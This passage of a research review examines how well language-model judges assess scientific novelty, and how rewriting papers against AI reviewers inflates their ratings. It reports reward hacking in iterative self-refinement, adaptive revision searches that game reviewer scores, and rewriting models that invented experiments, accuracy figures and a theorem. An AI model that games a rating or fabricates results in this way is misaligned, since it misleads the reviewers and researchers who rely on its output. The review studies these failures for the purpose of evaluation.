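*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges and experts reached opposite conclusions. The study used research questions instead of full proposals. The researchers reconstructed the questions behind 746 published computer-science papers, gave language models the earlier work those papers built on, and asked each model for five questions of its own. In 50 random cases, two experts and two model judges decided whether the published paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious.

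The experts preferred the authors' question in 78% and 56% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and the authors' in 8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's in 52% and the authors' in 18%.

The comparison method may explain some of the judges' preference. GPT-5.5 won a case if the highest-scoring of its five questions beat the authors' single one. If all six were equally good and a judge's scores were pure noise with no ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six (83%). The experts compared only one generated question with the authors' question, so GPT-5.5 had no such advantage with them. Their verdict is still discouraging for a search, because the question they saw had already ranked first among five and they usually thought it worse than the authors'.

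Agreement on individual cases was poor, even among the experts. They agreed with each other in 60% of cases, while two people answering at random with the same overall preferences would have agreed in 49%. Experts and judges agreed in 22% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair, which was only two to four points above the 19% to 36% expected by chance. The judges' verdicts therefore contained almost no information about which questions the experts would like.

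The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Gemini could detect this when instructed to look for it. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher means more dependent on a single source, it gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the authors' questions an average of 0.47. When the likely faults are already known, a rubric that lists them may therefore work better than a general question about novelty.

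The largest comparison is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited scientists who had written preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed about the puzzles in their own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints and produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for qualities including novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three model judges rated the hypotheses using the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. On every quality, the correlation between each judge's ratings and the scientists' was 0.35 or lower.

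Bao and colleagues' title refers partly to how models generate hypotheses, since they rarely propose that an expected effect is absent. But the study also measured how readily model judges approve of ideas. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. However, the judges only rated hypotheses and did not have to accept or reject any.

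Uniformly generous ratings don't affect a search that only ranks candidates, because the order stays the same, but they do matter if the search keeps everything above a pass mark. Bunched ratings are a problem in both cases because they barely distinguish good candidates from bad ones. When Bao and colleagues used the ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel, the predictions were no better than chance. Judges that compared the two hypotheses directly were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their preferences changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

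Two of the judges also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the survey isn't direct evidence that this preference was wrong. They also knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

Training a judge on the scientists' preferences helped. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way agreed with a biologist 69% of the time about which hypothesis was more novel. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61% agreement they found between conference reviewers, but the comparison is loose because those reviewers were assessing full papers, mostly in other fields. The result still shows that a model can partly learn experts' taste, and that prompted judges fall well short of what is possible.

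### Verdicts that change with the prompt

A judge's verdict on novelty can also depend on wording that few users would expect to matter. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges from Anthropic and OpenAI on pairs of ideas in which one should clearly be more novel. That idea came from a paper accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with ratings in the top tenth of its area. Most of the paper's reviewers had praised its originality and none had disputed it. In 154 pairs, the other idea came from a rejected paper at the opposite extreme. In another 154, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written it in a single attempt, given only the research area.

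The second set assumes that the human idea in each pair is better than the generated one, since no reviewer had assessed the generated ideas. To test this assumption, a computer science professor examined 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, including 25 pairs that a strong model judge had got wrong.

One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea in a pair novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning the reviewers. On pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was 52.6 percentage points less accurate with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, its accuracy changed by about 7 points between prompts, while Claude Opus 4.6's changed by 21. A test on human ideas alone would therefore make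 GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge and miss its sensitivity to the prompt on generated ideas, which are what it would judge in a search.

These accuracy figures count a tie as a failure, and some judges tied on more than a third of the pairs. The changed verdicts are a problem even if some of the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Giving the judges more help made little difference. Reducing their reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it. Showing them five related abstracts raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited literature search, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with only the five abstracts, even though GPT-5.6 Sol cost ten times as much. Related papers could also mislead a judge. One judge agreed with the reviewers that an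 idea combining two concepts was novel, but dismissed the idea when shown separate papers on each concept.

Some judges did well with a good prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure when it judged one idea at a time and the less novel ideas were generated. The prompt that mentioned reviewers also improved every judge on pairs with generated ideas. But finding a good prompt requires ideas whose novelty is already known. Sternlicht and colleagues also used the judges to compare two idea generators without knowing the right answers. Changing the prompt there reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points.

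### Comparison with later publications

Experts may be wrong about which ideas will turn out well, so *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used later publications to score ideas. The language model Llama 3.3 generated 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, it could retrieve papers published before June 2023. Jiang looked for similar papers among 27,589 published between June 2023 and December 2025. Each idea received the score of its most successful match, based on citations and publication at a leading conference, or zero if no paper was similar enough. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged each idea three times.

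The judge gave the two halves almost the same overall rating, 7.44 with retrieval and 7.40 without, but the score based on later publications was 2.5 times as high for the ideas made with retrieval. Among those ideas, the ones the judge rated as more novel tended to do worse on that score (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation for the other half was −0.14, which could be chance.

The negative correlation is only limited evidence against the judge, because the yardstick gives higher scores to ideas that resemble papers other people soon wrote. Such matches are more likely in busy areas, where an accurate judge might well rate an idea as less novel. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue truly original ideas. The judge's ratings of expected impact are a fairer test, because impact is closer to what the yardstick measures. Among the ideas made with retrieval, those ratings also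 had a negative correlation with the yardstick, of −0.22.

Jiang also found that 23 (28%) of the 83 ideas the judge rated above the median overall were above the median for later publications, compared with 36 (31%) of the other 117. Keeping only the ideas with above-median ratings would not have raised the share that did well on later publications. One of the judge's highest-rated ideas, a broad game-theoretic framework for AI alignment, scored 8 out of 10 but matched no later paper.

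The study has only one judge, and the matching relies on a similarity threshold. Llama's training data also runs to December 2023, six months past the date when Jiang started counting papers as later work, so it could include some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. That may have raised the scores of some ideas.

### Ideas before and after someone carried them out

The most direct way to test a judgement of a research idea is to do the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, used ideas from their earlier study, in which experts had rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. They randomly assigned 43 ideas from that study to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas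 came from, assessed the results.

| Average score out of 10 | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The model ideas also finished lower on all four, although with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. Scores given before the work was done were mostly weak predictors of the scores given afterwards. Among the model ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

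All the raters were people, so this tests how much an expert can tell from the description of an idea, not how well models judge. A model that imitated those experts perfectly would have had the same trouble.

Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. The researchers had made about three changes to each idea, all to details of the experiments. For six of the model ideas, they had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. The reviewers' comments were more informative. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One called an idea "worthy of acceptance at any conference" if the experiments worked, and admitted that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could judge the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had mostly overlooked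 before.

Selection may have contributed to the fall in scores. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favoured the same superficial qualities that impressed human reviewers, it would have raised the first set of scores without making the ideas better. Si and colleagues had no unranked model ideas for comparison, so we don't know how much of the fall this explains.

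The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. The reviewers' difficulty probably does carry over, because a description can't contain the results of experiments nobody has run. Some searches avoid this difficulty by running each idea and scoring the outcome.

### Why the results conflict

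The studies that used experts differ both in how well the experts agreed and in what they were comparing.

| Study | What the judges and experts assessed | Judges with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 50 proposals from nine systems | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 for the best three judges | Correlation of 0.56 |
| Kargupta and colleagues | 33 pairs of a generated proposal and a reference based on a funded project | 77% on impact, 72% on originality | 80% and 87%, on 15 pairs |
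| Sinhahajari and colleagues | 50 pairs of a generated question and a published author's | 22% to 40% | 60% |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses about the rater's own paper | Correlation of at most 0.35 | Not measured |

Disagreement between experts limits how closely any judge can agree with them. If two experts correlate at 0.56, even a judge that captured their shared opinion perfectly would correlate at only about 0.75 with either of them. Low agreement with one expert may reflect the expert's inconsistency as much as the judge's. The favourable results are also less reassuring, because agreeing with an expert as well as another expert does is a modest achievement when experts agree so little.

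The range of quality in the pool also matters. Nine systems of very different ability produce proposals that are fairly easy to tell apart, while several hypotheses about the same puzzle are likely to be closer in quality. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.55 with true quality in a varied pool, the same judge, making errors of the same size, would correlate at only about 0.31 in a pool where quality varies half as much. That drop would account for almost all of the difference between the results of Liu and colleagues and those of Bao and colleagues, although other differences between the studies surely contributed. Results from the less varied pool are the better guide to the late stages of an evolutionary search.

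A judge's preference for model-written text causes problems mainly when the pool mixes human and model ideas. If a model writes every candidate, a preference that raised all the scores equally would not change the ranking. A preference for a specific feature, such as confident talk of gaps in the literature, could still distort the ranking because some candidates have more of it than others.

Average agreement is also a poor guide to agreement on the candidates that a search keeps. If a judge's errors follow a bell curve, an overall correlation of 0.55 falls to about 0.20 among the top 1% of candidates by score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula gives no safe level of selection. None of these samples is big enough to show which case applies to real judges, because a set of 50 proposals contains, on average, half a proposal from the top 1%.

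## Experiments that optimise papers against an AI reviewer

In 2026 several groups had a language model revise the writing of finished papers to raise an AI reviewer's rating, leaving the experiments and results unchanged as far as they could. If the evidence stays the same, better science can't explain a higher rating. Better writing may explain some of the gain, but people disagree about how much.

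In these experiments, an AI reviewer is a general-purpose language model that reads a paper and reviewing instructions, then returns comments and a rating. On ICLR's 2025 ten-point scale, 5 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 means just above it, so a gain of one point can change a recommendation.

### An earlier experiment with student essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of the model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, a second copy rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays on the same rubric, and no rater scored more than one version from the same series of rewrites. The model and the raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the model scored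 the rewritten essays much higher than the raters did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human raters' scores. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not just from using a model as the judge. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history led the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same ways. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the raters' was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the raters also gave its later essays higher scores.

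These results suggest having the judge start afresh on each version as a precaution. The reviewers in the later experiments on papers did so, but the scores they gave still rose.

### Four experiments on research papers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each paper once in response to an AI reviewer's comments. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract of each paper. In each round, a model proposed several new abstracts, and the search kept the best one if its average rating beat the current abstract's.

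*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) let a model revise everything in a paper except its data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results, and kept a revision only if it improved the reviews. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. It had a model propose one type of edit per round and kept each edit regardless of its effect on the rating.

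| Study | Papers | AI reviewers | Rounds | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 from ICLR 2026 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | +0.45 on average, out of 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers and 20 journal papers | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | Significant rise for about 38% of the conference papers, averaging +0.88 (GPT) and +1.31 (Gemini) among those, out of 10 |
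| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 unpublished preprints | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Up to 8 | +1.21 on average, out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 submissions, a third of them rejected | Qwen3.6-35B | 10 | Higher for 36% of papers and lower for 22% |

The 0.45 figure is an average over 24 conditions, covering every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewers. Baumann and colleagues drew the papers at random and made only one version of each per condition, so they could not select versions that scored well by chance. Theirs is therefore the cleanest estimate of an average gain.

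This is not a clean estimate of the effect of presentation alone, though, because the prompts told the model to address every criticism. The researchers took five papers whose ratings had risen by at least a point and compared them with the originals. One had gained an invented experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another a theorem with no corresponding proof in the original. A reviewer that only reads the text has little chance of telling an invented experiment from a real one.

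Rewriting also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues represented the content and style of each abstract and introduction as a list of numbers, and found that the average similarity between papers rose by 6.5%. This would be a further concern in an evolutionary search, which relies on variety among its candidates.

Li and colleagues report gains averaged over the successful cases only. If the other 62% of papers gained nothing on average, the mean gain over all the conference papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 with GPT 5.4 Mini. That is still a large effect for the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. The journal papers, from *Nature Communications*, were harder to improve. Gemini's ratings rose significantly for four of the 20 and GPT's for only one. The journal papers are about twice as long as the conference papers, so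 the abstract is a smaller part of the text.

Yang and colleagues found the largest average gains, from 0.91 points with GPT-5-mini to 1.47 with Claude Sonnet 4, and three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. Another model compared the reviews before and after each round. Praise became stronger in 86% of rounds, but criticism became milder in only 68% and harsher in the other 32%. Criticism also became harsher in 16% of the rounds in which the rating rose. A search that uses only the rating would miss the reviewer's objections in those rounds.

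### Ratings that change without any editing

In *Review Arcade*, editing raised the ratings of 36% of papers. For comparison, Hatzel and colleagues had the same model review each unedited paper repeatedly. After ten repeats, 27% of the ratings were higher than at the start and 28% were lower. Editing therefore had a real but small effect. It added nine percentage points to the share of papers with higher ratings and cut six from the share with lower ratings.

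Their reviewer was also unusually inconsistent. When Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper three times with the prompt used in the editing loop, it gave 79% of papers at least two different ratings. Across four open-weight models and five prompts, the share was 41%, and for 22% of papers the ratings differed by more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The loop also kept edits that lowered the rating, so it applied almost no selection pressure. This probably explains much of the difference between its results and those of Yang and colleagues, who discarded such edits.

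Discarding them creates another problem, because the version with the best score got that score partly by luck, as in Smith and Winkler's examples. The effect was small here because Yang and colleagues averaged three reviews per version, and repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of just 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the model. The highest score among eight equally good versions would be only about 0.1 to 0.2 points too high, far less than the gains they measured.

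Li and colleagues took eight reviews of each paper before and after the change, and counted a success only if the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. Their 38% takes the best of three rewriting strategies for each paper, so chance alone could produce a success on up to 15% of papers. The test with GPT 5.4 Mini used one strategy on 20 papers, so one success would be expected by chance, and only one journal paper improved.

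Noise can also make weak papers look easier to improve than they are. A paper with an unusually low first rating will tend to get a higher one next time, even if nobody edits it. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewriting raised ratings by an average of 1.42 points for papers first rated between 1 and 3, and lowered them by 0.88 for papers first rated between 8 and 10. According to the paper, this pattern may partly come from the limits of the scale and from unusual ratings returning to normal. The change depended much less on human ratings of the papers than on these first ratings.

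Li and colleagues also succeeded more often with papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected (over 50%) than with borderline ones (under 30%). Their groups are less exposed to this problem because each paper's starting score was the average of eight ratings.

*Review Arcade* avoids this problem by grouping papers by the decisions people had made. Editing raised the ratings of 42% of the rejected papers and lowered those of 19%. When the same papers were rated again without edits, ratings rose for 26% and fell for 29%. Weak papers did gain more in that experiment, and the comparison with unedited papers rules out chance as the main reason.

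### Agreement with human reviewers

Hatzel and colleagues also tested how well six models, each with five prompts, matched the human reviews. The most accurate combination of model and prompt missed the average human rating by 0.65 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 points if every paper had been given a 2.5.

Qwen3.6-35B's ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with human ratings over the five prompts, slightly above the 0.26 between human reviewers of the same paper. The researchers compared each model's rating with the closest human rating, which inflates the models' correlations wherever a paper had several reviews. Changing the prompt could also turn a model from one of the most accurate into one of the least, and no prompt was best for every model.

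Baumann and colleagues found similarly weak agreement at ICLR. Their AI reviewers' ratings correlated with individual human ratings at 0.15, about as strongly as human ratings correlated with one another (0.14 in the same 60 papers). The ratings of the two AI reviewers they compared correlated at 0.49, which again suggests that models share preferences human reviewers don't have.

The AI reviewers in the study by Yang and colleagues did better. Their scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average human rating of 64 older ICLR papers. But the average of several people's ratings is easier to match than one person's rating, and those papers or their reviews may have been in the models' training data.

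### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher rating

Conference guidelines ask reviewers to consider clarity, so a clearer paper may deserve a better rating. Clearer writing may also help a reviewer notice merits the paper already had. On this view, the experiments partly show AI reviewers rating papers as they should.

The separate marks for soundness, contribution and presentation count against this as a full explanation. Li and colleagues had the reviewer give each a mark from 1 to 4, and in the successful cases the marks for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation. The reviewer had the full text each time, and a new abstract can't make the experiments sounder. However, the presentation marks may have started higher and had less room to rise.

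Their fluency control also doesn't rule out that the abstracts became clearer. It measured how predictable the abstracts were to an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and no strategy made them noticeably more fluent by this measure. But a specific claim is usually less predictable than a vague one and easier to understand. The most successful strategy included an instruction to make the abstract clearer. A second strategy also raised ratings, and this result is harder to explain by greater clarity because its instructions were to keep the exact meaning and emphasis of the original. A language model checked that the meaning had stayed the same, but no person did.

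Yang and colleagues ran a simpler revision agent on a subset of the papers, with the same model and the same number of rounds and reviews. It used a fixed set of common revisions and did not adapt its strategy to the reviewer's responses.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
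| Revision agent without an adaptive attack | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full adaptive search | 1.53 | 1.02 |

More than half of the full gain was available without tailoring the revisions to the reviewer. This partly supports the objection, since many authors would consider such revisions normal. But rounds that polished the prose or improved table formatting produced a new best version less than 30% of the time, while rounds that changed how the paper compared itself with earlier work did so 49% of the time. If readability were the main cause of the gain, polishing should have done better. Most rounds combined several edits, however, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one kind.

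One paper in the study went from a rating of 3 to 6. It tested five methods on two datasets, and the first review criticised it for using too few datasets. The revision described the same two datasets more favourably, and the new review praised the breadth of the experiments while repeating the criticism in milder terms. Clearer writing can't justify that praise, because the first review already had the number of datasets right.

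The same example also shows how hard it is to hold the science fixed. The original review listed the lack of an analysis of computing requirements as a weakness, and the review of the revised paper did not. Yang and colleagues count this among the weaknesses that the revision hid without fixing. But they also report that the revision added such an analysis to the discussion, in which case the criticism was fairly dropped. The revision also restated a known relationship as a formal proposition, although equations and proofs were supposed to stay unchanged.

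A blind check by three people raises a similar doubt. They compared the original and revised versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which, and only 20 pairs reached the average score that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for preserving the scientific content. The annotators gave the experimental set-up 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims only 0.97. Yang and colleagues read this as confirmation that the science was unchanged. A less generous reading is that the evidence stayed nearly the same while the claims changed. This reading weakens the description of the edits as mere presentation, but it doesn't support a higher rating, because a careful reviewer should have given a lower mark for soundness if the new claims were stronger.

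The other two experiments give less evidence about clarity. The rewriting by Baumann and colleagues added 78% more hedging words than it removed and 45% more emphatic ones. Some of the extra hedging may have been an improvement. Baumann and colleagues object mainly that nobody supervised the changes, which is a reason for authors to be careful but doesn't show that the ratings were undeserved.

In *Review Arcade*, the most effective setting allowed only cosmetic changes, mostly clarifications and reorganisation. The researchers leave open whether this counts as gaming. They also tried a prompt based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt, but without the instructions that might lead to substantive changes. Ratings rose for 31% of papers and fell for 25%, which was not significant by their standard. Some of the gain that Baumann and colleagues found may therefore have come from substantive changes,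 real or invented, although the two experiments also used different models.

Allowing the model to invent results helped less than one might expect, with ratings rising for 36% of papers and falling for 28%. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments nobody had run and seldom altered the numbers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards limited how much it invented, or that the reviewer detected contradictions between the additions and the rest of the paper.

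The most direct test of whether the papers improved would be to have human experts rate both versions of each paper without knowing which was which. None of the four experiments did this, so it is unknown how much of the gain in scores is deserved. Some of it is probably undeserved, because marks for soundness rose when only the abstract changed. Pan and colleagues did run such a test on essays, and the raters agreed with the model about grammar but not about depth, detail or style.

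The answer matters less for a search than for a conference. Conference reviewers can reasonably prefer the clearer of two equally good papers, but favouring a clearer write-up of the same result does not help a search that uses the rating to decide which research to build on.

### Other AI reviewers

If the gains came from one model's quirks, they should disappear when another model reviews the revised papers. Yang and colleagues tested this on a subset of papers. The rows below show the model that supplied feedback during revision, and the columns show the model that gave the final rating.

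| Revised against | Rated by Claude Sonnet 4 | Rated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rated by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Papers gained an average of 1.42 points when the model they were revised against also rated them, and 0.88 when a different model did, so about 60% of the gain carried over. More carried over between the two Claude models than between models from different companies, and almost none did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated papers revised against GPT-5-mini. Changing the reviewing guidelines made less difference than changing the model. Papers revised for ICLR's guidelines gained 1.20 points under those guidelines, 0.60 under NeurIPS's and 0.53 under ICML's. NeurIPS and ICML use a scale from 1 to 6, so the gains there were nearly as large relative to the length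 of the scale.

Li and colleagues tested the abstracts with larger models from the same companies, models from the other company and two different prompts. The abstracts succeeded less often in these tests, but the average gain among the successes stayed about the same. That average is less informative than it seems, because only fairly large rises counted as successes. Hatzel and colleagues didn't test other reviewers.

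*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers over several rounds using reviewers' comments. Human reviews guided the first revision and an AI reviewer guided the rest. The average rating rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. A separate system, Stanford Reviewer, also rated the later versions higher. *AppliedScientist* concludes from this agreement between reviewers that the gains reflect quality and not "optimization towards a single reviewer".

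The second reviewer helps rule out a quirk of the first, but not a preference that AI reviewers share. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, revisions meant to leave the evidence unchanged also raised a second model's ratings, so two AI reviewers can agree whether or not the research has improved. The weak correlation between AI and human ratings at ICLR is another reason to want a human as the second reviewer. *AppliedScientist* has a better argument in its comparison with self-revision. Feedback from its AI reviewer consistently raised ratings more than having the system revise the paper with a fixed self-review prompt. The comments therefore contained something useful for raising the rating, but such comments would also help a system game the reviewer.

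### More rounds

Repeated revision raises a paper's score more than a single rewrite does. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, Yang and colleagues gained 0.33 points from one rewrite and 1.53 from up to eight rounds of adaptive search. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, levelled off at ratings of about 5.0 to 5.5, around or just below the acceptance threshold, so the reviewers could still detect some faults that rewriting didn't remove.

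*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* finds that over three rounds of rewriting, most of the gain in ratings generally came in the first two. Its size depended on which models did the rewriting and reviewing. Only Claude Opus 4.8, when it revised several aspects of the writing together, raised the average rating from every reviewer with both prompts.

A larger search budget may still raise a rating that seems to have reached its limit. Li and colleagues chose one paper whose rating their standard search hadn't raised significantly, and increased the number of rounds from five to 50. The longer search used about 17 times the original budget and raised the rating by roughly one more point, after an earlier gain of half a point. This was a single paper, so the result shows only that failure in a short search doesn't prove the reviewer is robust.

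All of these searches are tiny compared with FunSearch's million candidates. Most of the abstract searches compared 20 rewordings, and the whole-paper searches tried at most eight or ten revisions. The flattening after a few rounds is weak evidence about a search thousands of times longer, especially one that could find a rare exploit. These experiments also can't locate a hacking threshold, the point at which further selection makes the work worse, because nobody measured the papers' true quality along the way.

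### Rewriting papers and evolving research

Every search described here starts with a finished paper and leaves its research unchanged. None changes the question, runs a new experiment or builds on an earlier discovery. They show that selection by an AI reviewer can reward presentation, but they don't show that it would fail to reward better research if the search could change the research too.

The effect is still large enough to be a concern. When Yang and colleagues had their reviewers rate the 64 older ICLR papers, the accepted papers averaged 0.94 points more than the rejected ones with either Claude model and 1.17 more with GPT-5-mini. Rewriting preprints added 1.47 and 1.24 points with the Claude models and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. These are different sets of papers, but rewriting changed the ratings by about as much as the average gap between accepted and rejected papers. A search could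 therefore easily keep a well-presented weak project over a badly presented strong one.

Changing a paper's presentation is also much quicker and cheaper than improving the research. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and $1, and a single rewrite of a whole paper cost about $0.25. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study needed an average of 103 hours to carry out one idea. A search that can change both the wording and the research will try many more changes to the wording for the same money, unless someone restricts what it may change.

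The gains from rewriting are limited, but they differ between papers. With GPT-5-mini as the reviewer, 58% of papers gained at least a point and 42% did not. A search system could revise every candidate until its rating stopped rising, but the remaining differences in rating might reflect the research more closely only if all candidates gained about equally from revision.

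## Automated research systems that select by judged quality

Some automated research systems use a model's judgments to choose which research to do, as well as how to present it. These judgments create selection pressure only if they determine which ideas the system carries out or which results it builds on. Grading a finished paper creates no selection pressure unless someone then uses the grades to choose between papers.

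| System | Choosing ideas | Steering the search | Grading the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | A model discards ideas it finds in the literature | Possible by design, but not done in the reported runs | An AI reviewer |
| The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | A model checks ideas against the literature | A model picks which experiments to extend | An AI reviewer, and human reviewers for three papers |
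| Co-Scientist (2025) | A model ranks hypotheses, and experts choose which to test | A model's ranking decides which hypotheses to refine | Experts and laboratory tests |

### The first AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Sakana AI that writes complete machine-learning papers for about $15 each. A person supplies a small working experiment and one or two sample ideas. A language model proposes about 50 more, checks each one against a database of papers, and drops those that look too similar to published work. It then edits the code, runs up to five rounds of experiments and writes a paper, which GPT-4o reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines.

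The design allows the review scores to inform the next ideas, which would make the scores a form of judged fitness. But in the reported runs, Lu and colleagues saved time by generating all the ideas before any reviews came back. They saw no drop in the average review score from doing this, so the feedback may not have been adding much.

The novelty check was therefore the main step at which a model's judgment removed ideas, and each model checked its own ideas. In one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 49 of its 51 ideas, GPT-4o passed 41 and Llama 3.1 passed 31. Only 17 of GPT-4o's 41 ideas then got through the experiment stage, so failed experiments removed more of its ideas than the novelty check did.

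The AI reviewer gave Claude Sonnet 3.5's 38 papers a mean score of 3.82. The best paper got a 6, about the average human score for an accepted NeurIPS paper. That 6 is weak evidence of quality, because the reviewer's scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with the average human score on 500 human-written ICLR papers. If the same correlation held for the generated papers and scores followed a bell curve, human reviewers would rate the top paper only about 0.4 standard deviations above the average one.

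Lu and colleagues examined one paper closely. Its main figures matched the experiment logs, but it described a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure. It also named the wrong type of GPU, and a component meant to enlarge the input effectively did nothing. The AI reviewer rejected the paper but only partly identified the faults the researchers considered most serious.

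### An audit with almost no selection

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had the system use GPT-4o to look for ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation software. Its novelty check passed all ten ideas it generated and both sample ideas the researchers had supplied. The generated ideas included micro-batching, a well-known technique. One of the samples was "e-fold cross-validation", and the database the system searched contained papers on it under that name. The check had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trials.

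Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The e-fold experiment was supposed to compare several settings but used the same one throughout and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The resulting paper made e-fold look more accurate than the standard method, although e-fold can only save computing time.

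The AI reviewer recommended rejecting all seven generated papers, but it missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including at least four of the five that a conference had accepted. It may therefore have rejected the generated papers more because it rejects most papers than because it can detect faults.

The novelty check rejected nothing and the reviewer only graded finished papers, so selection by judged quality can't explain these faults. They seem to have come from the model and the software around it. The audit covered only one dataset and one research area, and a current model would probably avoid many of the coding errors.

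### Tree search in the second AI Scientist

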